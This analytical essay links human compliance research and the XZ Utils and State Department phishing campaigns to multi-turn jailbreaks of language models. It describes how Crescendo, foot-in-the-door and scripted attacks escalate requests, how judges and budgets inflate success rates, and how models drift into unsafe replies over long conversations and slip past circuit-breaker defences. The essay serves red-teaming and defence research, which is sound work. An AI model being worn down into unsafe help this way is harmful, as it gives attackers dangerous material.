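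Rittle (1981) proposed that doing a favour changes how people see helping, rather than how they see themselves. Most people expect some risk in helping a stranger, but the stranger usually smiles and thanks them. In Rittle's experiment, people came across a child struggling with a vending machine. Those who helped rated their own altruism about the same as people who had never met the child, but they were less likely to think that helping a stranger leads to trouble. Dolinski reports that many researchers reject the conclusion, partly because most of the participants helped without being asked. The idea still matters for security, because an insurance clerk who answers three harmless calls may come to think that answering is safe, whether or not she grows fond of the caller.

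### How large the effect is

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, found a correlation of 0.17 between hearing the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree, that corresponds to 58.5 percent of those who heard the small request and 41.5 percent of those who didn't. By the same measure, Freedman and Fraser's soap result comes to about 0.32, and the result for the two safe-driving signs to about 0.59. The experiments that made the effect famous therefore show a much larger effect than is usual. An effect of 0.17 would persuade some clerks who would otherwise have refused, but it wouldn't get nearly everyone to grant a request that they would normally refuse.

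Beaman and colleagues had reached a similar view a year earlier, when they found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. The effect could still be real, because many small experiments will miss a small effect.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct repetition of one of the original experiments in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, making a small request first made people more likely to agree to a larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance also fell between the two dates, which complicates the result because a small effect is hard to detect when hardly anyone agrees to the large request. Even so, the original procedure no longer reliably produces the original result.

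Dillard and colleagues found that the effect requires a prosocial topic, meaning that the request has to be for a good cause or for someone who needs help. They also found that an incentive for the first request matters, but the delay between requests doesn't. The need for a prosocial topic limits which attacks the effect can explain. It could help a caller who pretends to be a colleague in difficulty, because he is asking for help, but it would be less useful to someone selling fake investments.

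Agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one even when a website makes both requests. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a website supporting a humanitarian organisation. The request for a donation was more successful when a page asking them to sign a petition came first. Because visitors didn't interact with a person, this is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on liking, though they may have warmed to the organisation.

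A small first request can make people less likely to agree to a larger one, depending on when the larger request comes and who makes it. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the large request either immediately after the small one or two days later, and through either the same person or someone new. Three of the four combinations raised compliance above that of a control group that never heard the small request. Compliance fell below the control group's when the same person asked again immediately. Obligation would predict this, because people had just done the requester a favour and were already being asked for another.

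Other experiments don't show this reversal. Reingen (1978) asked students a few questions about a charity that fights heart disease and then, in the same conversation, asked for a donation. He raised more money than when he asked directly. Perhaps a donation seems like the natural end of a conversation about the charity, while an unrelated second demand seems like an imposition. In a 1999 review of the field, Burger argued more broadly that findings differ because a small request sets off several processes at once, some making people more willing and others less, and the details of the situation determine which have the stronger effect.

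If Burger is right, there is no single explanation, and one can't predict the outcome of a campaign by counting its steps. Five requests from one caller in one afternoon may be less effective than two requests from different callers a week apart.

### Rapport without a favour

Social engineers often spend time with people without asking for anything, as the insurance caller did on Thursday. Freedman and Fraser's control suggests that this should achieve little, but it involved telling people about a consumer organisation, which is not much like a friendly chat. Dolinski, Nawrat and Rudak (2001) tested something closer to a friendly chat.

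Daniel Howard telephoned Americans to sell cookies for a hunger charity, and sold more when he first asked people how they were feeling and responded to their answer. He thought that people who had just said they felt fine would find it inconsistent to refuse to help the needy. Nawrat tested this explanation in Poland, where people often answer this question with a complaint. She asked students in dormitories how they were coping with the coming exams before asking them to help with a collection for a children's home. The question raised the share who left their contact details from 27.5 to 62.5 percent, and students who said they felt bad or so-so were as willing to help as those who said they felt good.

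Dolinski and colleagues proposed that the exchange itself matters much more than the content of the answer. Strangers usually address each other in monologues, such as a sales pitch or an announcement, whereas friends take turns. A short dialogue might therefore lead people to treat a stranger as they would someone they know.

To test this, they approached students on a Polish campus and asked for money for children with special needs. They used eight versions, with fifty students in each. In half of the versions the experimenter only talked, and in the other half she asked a question and listened to the answer. They also varied whether she mentioned the student's mood and whether she stressed something she and the student had in common. On average, 31 percent gave money after a dialogue and 11 percent after a monologue. Neither a mention of mood nor a shared identity made a significant difference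 in the monologues.

Most of the conversations lasted less than 25 seconds, and their length doesn't seem to explain the results. One version of the dialogue and one of the monologue both took about 16 seconds, but 36 percent of people gave money after the dialogue and 16 percent after the monologue. After a longer monologue of about 21 seconds, 12 percent gave money.

Dialogue also made people more likely to agree when the request didn't support a good cause. When the researchers sold incense sticks on the street, about one in seventeen passers-by bought some after a sales pitch, compared with about one in five after a discussion of whether men or women have the better sense of smell. Rapport may therefore work in commercial settings where, judging by Dillard and colleagues' findings, the foot-in-the-door effect doesn't.

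Answering a question could itself count as a small favour, in which case these experiments only repeat Freedman and Fraser's on a smaller scale. Another experiment by Dolinski and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Shortly after a flood in Wrocław, they stopped people in the street and asked for a 15-minute interview about the local press. With no conversation beforehand, 20 percent agreed. After a chat about the colour of the new phone booths, about 36 percent agreed, whether or not the experimenter had shared their opinion. After a conversation about the flood clean-up, 43.3 percent agreed if he had shared their opinion, but only 23.3 percent if he hadn't.

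Everyone who talked about the flood had done him the same small favour by answering his question. If the favour alone had been enough, disagreement shouldn't have mattered. The most natural explanation is that people stopped feeling on friendly terms with him, although irritation could also have cancelled the favour's effect.

Dolinski's account probably gives too little weight to closeness. In an American experiment by Aune and Basil (1994), 5 of 51 students gave to charity when asked directly, 13 of 51 when the experimenter first asked how they were, and 24 of 51 when she first established that they attended the same university. Both friendlier approaches were dialogues, so dialogue alone can't explain why one worked almost twice as well as the other. Burger and colleagues (2001) found that people were more willing to help someone after spending a short time in the same room without talking.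 This seems inconsistent with Freedman and Fraser's result for familiarity. The difference may be that a person in the room leaves more of an impression than the name of an organisation heard over the phone.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the evidence above to showing what weeks of friendly contact do. It studies romance baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online over a long period before asking for money or steering them into a fake investment. Participants chatted for about a week with what they believed were ordinary partners, some human and some language models. At the end, the partner made a harmless request. Participants complied with 46 percent of the models' requests and 18 percent of the human operators', and they also trusted the models more.

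The study of rapport had no comparison group that received the request from a stranger. Everyone chatted for days before the request, so the study shows that some partners build trust better than others, but not how many people would have complied on the first day. The experiments with proper controls cover only seconds or minutes, much less time than the weeks that the scams last.

### Milgram's switches

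The requests in all these experiments were fairly innocent. The best-known example of people moving from harmless acts to terrible ones comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know it. They were told to start at 15 volts and go up 15 volts at a time, through thirty switches, to 450. In Milgram's first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

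In 1981 Steven Gilbert drew attention to the gradual increase in shocks in Milgram's obedience experiment, which most readers had taken as a lesson about authority. Hardly anyone would object to giving a shock of 15 volts, and somebody who has just given 15 has no good reason to refuse 30. Each shock is only slightly worse than the last, so a participant who wants to stop has to explain why this step is wrong when the one before it was acceptable. By stopping, he also partly admits that he should have stopped earlier. Dolinski cites Gilbert for the parallel with totalitarian governments, which rarely demand extremely immoral acts at the beginning and raise their demands over time.

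Gilbert's argument requires only that the participant lack a clear point at which to stop, whereas self-perception requires him to come to see himself as a person who gives shocks. A bank clerk could face the same difficulty if a caller asks for a customer's branch, then the type of account, then the month it was opened.

The main weakness is that Milgram never compared the thirty small steps with a single order to give 450 volts at the start, so his results don't show how much of the obedience came from the gradual increase. It seems very likely that fewer people would have obeyed the single order, but this is a guess, because nobody ran that experiment and, for ethical reasons, nobody will now.

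Milgram's variations also show that small steps alone can't have been enough to produce the obedience he saw. When participants could choose the level of each shock, only one of forty went to the maximum and most stayed near the bottom. They had the same switches and had given the same early shocks, but nobody was telling them to go higher. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, the share who obeyed fell to about a fifth.

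Another objection comes from where people stopped. In a 2008 reanalysis of Milgram's data, Dominic Packer found that disobedient participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the man in the other room first demanded to be let out. So people could stop partway through a gradual series of steps if something gave them a reason to. This doesn't fit the idea that each step makes the next one steadily harder to refuse. It is compatible with Gilbert's view, though, and supports part of it, since it suggests that a series is harder to resist when no step gives people a clear reason to stop.

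### Two campaigns

Researchers in a laboratory can choose the requests and add a control group, but evidence from real attacks is limited to the attackers' messages that have been found. Two recent campaigns left unusually full records.

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely by himself. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz Open Source Attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public mailing lists and code records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, followed by more good ones. In the spring of 2022, people with no history in the project began to complain on the mailing list that Collin was too slow, and one of them called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited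 what he could do, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many of the affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later because his logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

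Over more than two years, Jia Tan mostly did favours for Collin, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect depends on the target granting small requests first. Obligation therefore fits this case better than self-perception. So does rapport, since the two also corresponded in private. Complaints from what looked like other users added pressure. Cox thinks the complainers were probably part of the attack, though nobody has proved it.

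Collin may simply have drawn a reasonable conclusion from evidence that the attacker had manufactured, and this may account for as much as any of the explanations above. Two years of competent work is real evidence of competence, and most volunteers who do it are honest. Someone who owed Jia Tan nothing and read the whole public record for the first time in 2022 might well have given the same access, in which case Collin's judgement hadn't shifted improperly.

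The last step is also unlike anything in the experiments. Jia Tan didn't have to ask Collin to accept a backdoor, because Collin had already granted the access needed to add one. After 2022, training Collin to be suspicious of large requests wouldn't have helped, but requiring a second person to review every release might have.

*Same Sea, New Phish* (2025), a report by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes the other, much shorter campaign, which began in May 2025 with an email to Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia. The sender called herself Claudie S. Weber, claimed to work for the US State Department, and invited him to an online consultation. She wrote from a Gmail account but copied in several addresses at the department's domain. The Citizen Lab found no sign that she existed. It noted that the department's mail server seems to accept messages to any address, so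 copies sent to invented colleagues wouldn't have bounced.

Giles was interested but wasn't sure he could make the date. The sender didn't press him in the emails that followed. She suggested he register as a guest on a State Department platform, so that he could also join later meetings, and sent official-looking instructions to create app-specific passwords and pass them on. These codes let older programs into a Google account without the usual second login step, and anyone who has one can read the account's email. Giles created the codes and sent them.

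Consistency plausibly played some part here, since he had shown interest in the meeting and registering was the natural next step. The unhurried pace also fits the experiments on rapport, because a back-and-forth exchange resembles a dialogue between colleagues. But consistency and rapport are meant to explain why someone grants a request that he can see is large. The instructions presented the password as a formality needed to join the platform, but it actually gave the attackers access to his account. If he didn't know what the password could do, he may have thought he was granting another small request.

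The two campaigns therefore relied a good deal on their targets not knowing key facts, a factor that Freedman and Fraser kept out of their experiments. The householders knew exactly what they were being asked to do when someone requested a big sign in their garden. Collin couldn't see who Jia Tan was, and Giles had good reason to think that the password was something else.

The fresh-judge test couldn't settle how much the earlier emails mattered, because a similar expert who hadn't received them might have ignored the instructions only because they make no sense without an invitation. A better test would be to have another expert read the whole correspondence without having taken part in it. If that expert also found the request reasonable, the emails served as evidence for it. If only Giles found it reasonable, taking part in the exchange had probably influenced his judgment.

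Nobody can run that test on either man now, and nobody knows how many other maintainers turned away a helpful newcomer or how many other experts never answered an invitation. Investigators write up the campaigns that got far enough for someone to notice, so even a large collection of cases would make patience look more reliable than it is.

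## What escalating conversations do to language models

Researchers can run the same attack on a language model thousands of times and count the failures as well as the successes, but nobody can rerun the XZ attack with a different maintainer. There is therefore much more evidence on models than on real campaigns against people. Most of it compares an attacker who can hold a conversation with one who can send only a single message. As in the two papers from 2024, some of the difference may come from extra attempts after a refusal rather than from the small steps.

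### The shape of the conversation

The invented conversation about fraud followed the usual pattern of a multi-turn escalation. It opened harmlessly, and each later request built on the model's last reply. By the end of such a conversation, the model has written much of the relevant material itself, so the last request can refer back to it in a few mild words.

Messages in ordinary conversations also depend on what came before. Someone planning a dinner with a chatbot might write "now make it for twelve", which is unclear to anyone who hasn't read the earlier messages. In the notation of *MT-JailBench*, the model's reply at turn *t* is *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *q*ₜ is the user's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before it. An isolated check examines only *q*ₜ, but in an escalating conversation most of the meaning of the last request is in *H*ₜ₋₁, about half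 of which the model wrote.

This makes the fresh-judge test harder to apply. A fresh model that receives only the last message can't tell what it refers to, so its answer doesn't show how it judges the harm. A fair test would spell out the last request in full and give that version to both a fresh model and the model in the conversation. If only the model in the conversation complied, the conversation would have shifted its judgement. The best-known measurements are less strict than this test.

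Crescendo made the escalating structure widely known in 2024, when Russinovich and colleagues reported that their automated version scored 29 to 61 percent higher than other jailbreaks on GPT-4. Weng, Jin and colleagues' *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), a different paper from Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper of the same name, turned each harmful goal into twelve increasingly harmful requests and reported an average success rate of 94 percent on seven models.

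### Human testers and scripted conversations

Developers used to test their defences mainly with automated attacks that send one message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared six automated attacks with expert human testers, who conversed with models protected by four different defences through an ordinary chat window. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the testers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10 percent of the time.

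The testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge that a model's developers had tried to remove from it. This differs from getting a model to stop refusing, because it suggests that some of the knowledge was still in the model and could be recovered through patient questioning.

The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages from the testers, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. The collection shows how experts tend to succeed, but not how many of those messages they needed. The comparison with automated attacks also can't isolate the effect of having several turns, because the testers were human experts as well. An expert with all afternoon to write a single message might also have beaten the automated attacks.

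In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the number of turns. They collected 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. A language model wrote all of the user's messages for each conversation in advance, and the researchers tried each script on several other models. They kept the scripts that worked and used them to train the writing model for the next round. They then compared the scripts with single-message attacks that a different program had written for the same goals.

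The scripts succeeded more often than single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. Song and colleagues found that six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percent for the five types of harm where single messages did worst.

However, the comparison is biased in favour of the scripts. A script normally entered the collection only if it had already succeeded in at least three quarters of the combinations of target model and judge, while the single messages came from another method and were not selected this way. Choosing the types of harm with the lowest single-message scores also makes some improvement likely, because a few of those scores will have been low by chance.

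A smaller experiment by Song and colleagues avoids the most serious part of this problem. They had the writer turn 50 harmful requests it hadn't trained on into scripts, and they didn't filter out the scripts that failed. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the first attempt.

| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
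| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The scripts still did better than the single messages, but by much less, and the longer scripts did worse than the shorter ones on Llama. This may be partly because the writer had trained mostly on scripts of up to six turns, and its longer ones drifted further from the original goal. The single-message rates are also rough, since 8 percent of 50 requests is only four. Even the clearest difference, on Llama, could come from the new wording as easily as from the extra turns.

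The writer finished each script before the conversation began, so it had to guess the replies that its later messages referred to. Crescendo writes each message after reading the model's last reply. *MT-JailBench* replaced only Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of other attacks, and the success rate dropped substantially. The two strongest attacks in the paper's controlled comparison both respond to the model's actual replies. This suggests that referring back to the replies helps an attacker, though the ways of writing messages also differ in other respects.

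### Many chances at the same request

A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a message once and answer it the next time. Suppose it complies with a particular request 2 percent of the time, regardless of earlier attempts. Fifty attempts then give the attacker a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, the same chance the teenager had with his fifty shops. The chance passes 50 percent by the 35th attempt and 95 percent by the 149th.

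The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. A model could have an average failure rate of 2 percent because attacks always succeed on two goals out of a hundred and never on the others. Fifty attempts at a goal would then be no more likely to succeed than one. A defender therefore can't tell from an average rate over many goals how much persistence will help an attacker.

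Song and colleagues also tested four older collections of attacks, recording how many attacks succeeded within one, five and ten attempts, and the results include examples close to both extremes. With RedQueen, a collection built from templates, 2.9 percent of attacks on a small DeepSeek model succeeded on the first attempt and 22.5 percent within ten. If every attempt had independently had the same 2.9 percent chance, 25.5 percent would have succeeded within ten, so repetition helped almost as much as it could. With CoSafe, the rate on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 1.9 percent on the first attempt to only 4.4 percent within ten, although equal chances would have given about 17 percent. A few CoSafe scripts probably worked fairly often, while most hardly ever did. Different judges scored the two cases, so the results don't show which model is safer.

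Repeated attempts make it harder to interpret comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Cisco, which sells security products, reports that single-turn attacks succeeded 2.19 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and multi-turn attacks 11.16 percent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.74 and 24.68 percent. Both models seem to have become less cautious during the conversations, since multi-turn attacks succeeded about five times as often against Claude Opus 4.5 and nine times as often against GPT-5.4.

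But five or six independent attempts, each with a 2.19 percent chance of success, would also produce at least one success about 11 percent of the time, and about ten attempts at 2.74 percent would account for the second gap. An attacker who rephrases the request after each refusal can easily make that many attempts in one conversation. The difference could therefore arise without any change in the model's judgement. This doesn't show that repeated attempts caused it, because the attempts in a real conversation aren't independent.

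Cisco also found that a single setting could matter more than either of these gaps. When it turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by almost 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test.

### The attacker's budget and the judge

Some attacks are explicitly search methods. TEMPEST, for example, explores many branches of a conversation, continuing them with different strategies. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), it reached success rates of 97 to 100 percent on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. Such rates depend on how much the attacker is allowed to search as well as on how good each conversation is.

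*MT-JailBench* measures how much of the published success depends on such conditions. The researchers first ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, with settings close to those in the original papers and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and didn't let it start over after a failure. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed on it, whereas each attack had originally relied on one judge.

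The results for GPT-5 show how much this matters. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
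| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Chain of Attack appears more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the first column, but Crescendo is clearly ahead in the last. The smaller budget hurt the attacks that rely most on trying another route. Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly, X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker can approach the goal from a different direction. Crescendo did no worse on GPT-5 with the smaller budget, so the extra exchanges had not helped it much.

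The success rate of the foot-in-the-door attack in the table, which is the one by Weng and colleagues, depended little on the larger budget but heavily on the judge. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 86.8 percent of goals according to its own judge, but for only 17.6 percent according to all three judges. The first rate is close to what Weng and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on HarmBench, so the attack seems to have worked as they described. The judges differ on whether the replies were harmful enough to count.

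Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and one overly strict judge could reject a reply that would be useful to a criminal. The rates in the last column may therefore be too low. The attacks are still not harmless, since Crescendo succeeded with 67.3 percent of the goals on GPT-4o under the same strict conditions.

The choice of judge can matter even more than this. In *MultiBreak*, the filter model Llama Guard flagged 0.6 percent of GPT-5's responses to the CoSafe attacks as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 51.9 percent. Song and colleagues also had people label a sample of responses from other models, and the results suggest that a judge that works well on one model's style of answer may do badly on another's. On the small DeepSeek model's responses, Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2 percent of the time and the GPT judge only 13.4 percent. On GPT-4.1-mini's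 responses, the GPT judge agreed with people 91.3 percent of the time and Llama Guard 79.2 percent.

*MT-JailBench* also compared two ways of restarting an attack. X-Teaming planned a different strategy for each run, while Crescendo kept the same strategy and only varied its wording at random. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. An attacker can therefore gain a good deal by repeating the same strategy with different wording.

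Even the strictest of these comparisons only compares one multi-turn attack with another. It shows which attack best uses a limited number of exchanges, but it doesn't include an attacker who asks for the harmful content at the start and spends the remaining exchanges rephrasing the request. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the small steps contributed to Crescendo's success. They may matter a lot, since Crescendo does well with few exchanges, but its wording and its use of the model's replies could explain much of the result.

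### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers question the model, respond to its answers and change their approach over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model with an independent 98 percent chance of resisting each attempt would score 98 percent with a budget of one and 36 percent with a budget of fifty. The score therefore reflects resistance to persistent attackers much better than an average over single attempts does.

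OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in these tests. The attackers differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise particular attacks. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in its products, so the results apply to the model alone.

Astra also improved on conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message reveals what the user intends. The model has to infer the user's purpose from the whole conversation, so these tests come closer than the jailbreak tests to cases where messages are harmful in combination. Improving on them doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become harder to wear down.

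Anthropic reports less change for Claude Opus 5, which performed similarly to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn tests. It did produce fewer failed and borderline responses in a new set of multi-turn conversations about elections. The safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat service further improved the results in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

Each company chose its own attackers, topics and scoring rules, so their results can't show which company makes the more resistant model. OpenAI's results are good evidence that training can make multi-turn attacks harder, but weaker evidence of how it does so, because the score would improve whether the model became less likely to fail at each attempt or more resistant to gradual pressure.

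### Fifty replies later

Measuring each of the model's replies can separate these possibilities better than a final success rate can. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) did this with three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who pursued one harmful goal, continuing even after the first copy had given an unsafe reply. The goal concerned either specialised medical advice or weapons. Llama Guard classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

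In the short version of the experiment, each side produced two alternative messages at every step, and Salmani and Lewis followed all 2,048 resulting conversations to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and goal. In the long version, they followed 2,500 separate conversations per model and goal to the 51st reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard classified as safe.

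| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical advice | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In these conversations, the share of safe replies fell by at least 39 percentage points by the sixth reply and kept falling, which repeated tries at constant odds can't explain. If each reply were an independent try, the share would stay roughly level. A model that replied safely 90 percent of the time would give at least one unsafe reply in almost every conversation of 51 replies, but its 51st reply would be as likely to be safe as its first.

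The fall in safe replies still doesn't prove that the model's resistance weakened step by step. Suppose a model has a constant 10 percent chance of giving in at each reply and never goes back to refusing once it has. Its share of safe replies would drop to 53 percent by the sixth reply, not far from the 46 percent that GPT-OSS-20B reached on medical advice. By the 51st reply the share would be almost zero, so the real models must sometimes have returned to safe answers.

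This explanation fits less well where the first replies were all safe. For those models and goals, the chance of complying must have started low and risen. Either the conversation made the model more likely to comply with the same request, or the simulated user found better ways of asking. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests record when the first unsafe reply occurs, to help separate a growing tendency to comply from a failure to recover.

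After roughly 15 to 20 exchanges, Llama Guard classified about half or more of the user's messages as safe for most of the rest of the conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. So the decline didn't simply follow increasingly blatant requests. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remained in the context and made later ones more likely. They also point out that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful goal by referring to something earlier, as the last request in an escalating conversation does.

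Unlike in Crescendo, the user in these conversations asks for something harmful at the very beginning, so they test persistence more than gradual escalation. A foot-in-the-door experiment would start with a small request that almost anyone would grant, whereas here the model usually starts by declining a large one. After declining once, the models that Salmani and Lewis tested often did not decline again, although people's tendency to stay consistent with their earlier behaviour would, if anything, predict another refusal.

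The study also covers only two harmful requests and three fairly small models, and the first-reply figures in the short version come from only two replies in each of ten runs. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly hostile conversation could influence the judge, Llama Guard. If it did, some of the shift in judgement would be Llama Guard's. They didn't test the harmful requests after harmless conversations of the same length, so their figures can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content.

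There is some evidence that safeguards weaken even without an attacker. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement concerned people in distress, most of whom aren't trying to bypass the safeguards and may badly need them. It deserves some weight because OpenAI had access to real conversations and little reason to exaggerate the problem. However, it included no measurements and described the models of that time.

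Harm can also build up over a conversation without any change in the program. Salmani and Lewis mention Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, which an American charity withdrew after users reported that it kept recommending weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. They describe Tessa as rule-based, meaning it followed set rules instead of generating its answers as ChatGPT does. Repeating the same bad advice could do more harm each time, even if Tessa was no more likely to give it in the tenth message than in the first.

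ChatGPT's reported decline is different because the safeguards became less reliable. But even without an attacker, more than the length of the conversation may change. A person in distress may return to the same subject many times, describe it in more detail and explain why the usual advice hasn't helped. The model then has a growing record of the user's reasons and of its own earlier attempts to respond to them.

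## Why earlier turns change a model's answer

Earlier turns can affect a model's next answer only through the text they leave in its context. Researchers have proposed at least four ways this might happen. The conversation may lead the model to treat a harmful answer as harmless. The model may continue the pattern of its earlier replies, or behave as though it had committed to helping. It may also come to treat the user as trustworthy. Knowing which of these matters most would help defenders, because each places the cause in a different part of the conversation.

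### Harmful text in a harmless conversation

Russinovich and colleagues suspected that Crescendo works because no single message in it looks clearly harmful, so nothing triggers the refusal the model learned in training. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this inside two small Llama models.

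As a model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an internal representation, which depends on that token and everything before it. In these models, the list has 4,096 numbers at each stage of processing. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected representations from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. The probe correctly classified more than 99 percent of the tokens held back from training.

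Next they took five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded and fed the last *k* exchanges of each back to the model, including the final, harmful reply. With *k* = 1, the input contained only the last message and the reply to it. With *k* = 2, it also contained the exchange before that, and so on up to the full conversation. The reply was identical each time, so any change in its representation had to come from the earlier text.

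As *k* grew, the probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop at *k* = 2. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike the harmful examples the probe had learned from. By the end of the conversation, the models represented the reply as more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share of harmful tokens rose considerably.

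People also read the same words differently in different places. One of the five conversations starts with the history of a war and ends with instructions for an improvised weapon. A reader would find those instructions less alarming in a history book than in a leaflet, usually with good reason, since few people read history books to learn how to make weapons. But the instructions work equally well wherever an attacker finds them. If this explanation is right, the model's judgement shifts because the model has more information than a fresh judge, and the extra information misleads it.

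One of the two models had an additional defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts the output when the model's internal representations resemble those of harmful text. Its developers had trained it on single exchanges, so it should do badly against a conversation that keeps the representations looking harmless. Crescendo did succeed in 54.2 percent of automated attacks on this model, compared with an average of 3.8 percent for unfamiliar single-message attacks in the developers' own tests. However, the automated attacker could go back and try again up to ten times, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

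All five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined closely were successful attacks. If the representation of the final reply looks just as harmless in failed attacks, it can't explain why some attacks work and others don't. The researchers also didn't test the same reply at the end of an equally long conversation on another topic. The probes were trained only on single exchanges, so almost any multi-turn conversation might have confused them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

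The experiment also measured how the model represented a harmful reply that already existed, which is different from deciding to write one. A model that refuses usually does so in its first few words. A more direct test would push the representations back towards the harmful examples during an attack and count the refusals. If the model still complied, the harmless look of the conversation would probably be a side effect of the attack rather than the reason it works.

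### Continuing a pattern

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes text. A trained model can also pick up a task from examples in its context, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a message lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model will usually give the French for it without being asked to translate.

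A model's earlier replies can serve as examples in the same way. After four full answers, the context shows an assistant that answers fully, so a fifth full answer is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

A simplified calculation shows how this could build up. Suppose a model starts with a 5 percent expectation that the assistant in this conversation is permissive and answers everything, and a 95 percent expectation that it is cautious and answers borderline questions half the time. The permissive assistant is twice as likely to answer a borderline question, so each such answer doubles the odds that the assistant is permissive. Five answers raise those odds from 1:19 to 32:19, which is a rise in probability from 5 to about 63 percent. Answers to harmless questions leave the odds unchanged, because both assistants would have given them.

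Real models don't do this sum explicitly, but it shows how the two explanations differ. If the attack works by keeping the conversation innocent, the attacker should avoid anything questionable for as long as possible, but if it works by setting a pattern, slightly questionable answers should help more than innocent ones. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by changing only how questionable the earlier answers are, while keeping the last request and the number of turns the same.

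In one test of the role of the model's replies, Bullwinkel and colleagues blocked the earlier replies from influencing the final one. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful. In others, the blocking made little difference. So some attacks seem to depend partly on the model's own words, and others mainly on what the user wrote.

They also gave the model the whole conversation, including its replies, as one long user message. The probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked, so the model doesn't seem to need any sign that the earlier replies were its own. This counts against the idea that the model copies its own replies specifically, but it fits with learning from context, where an example works no matter who wrote it.

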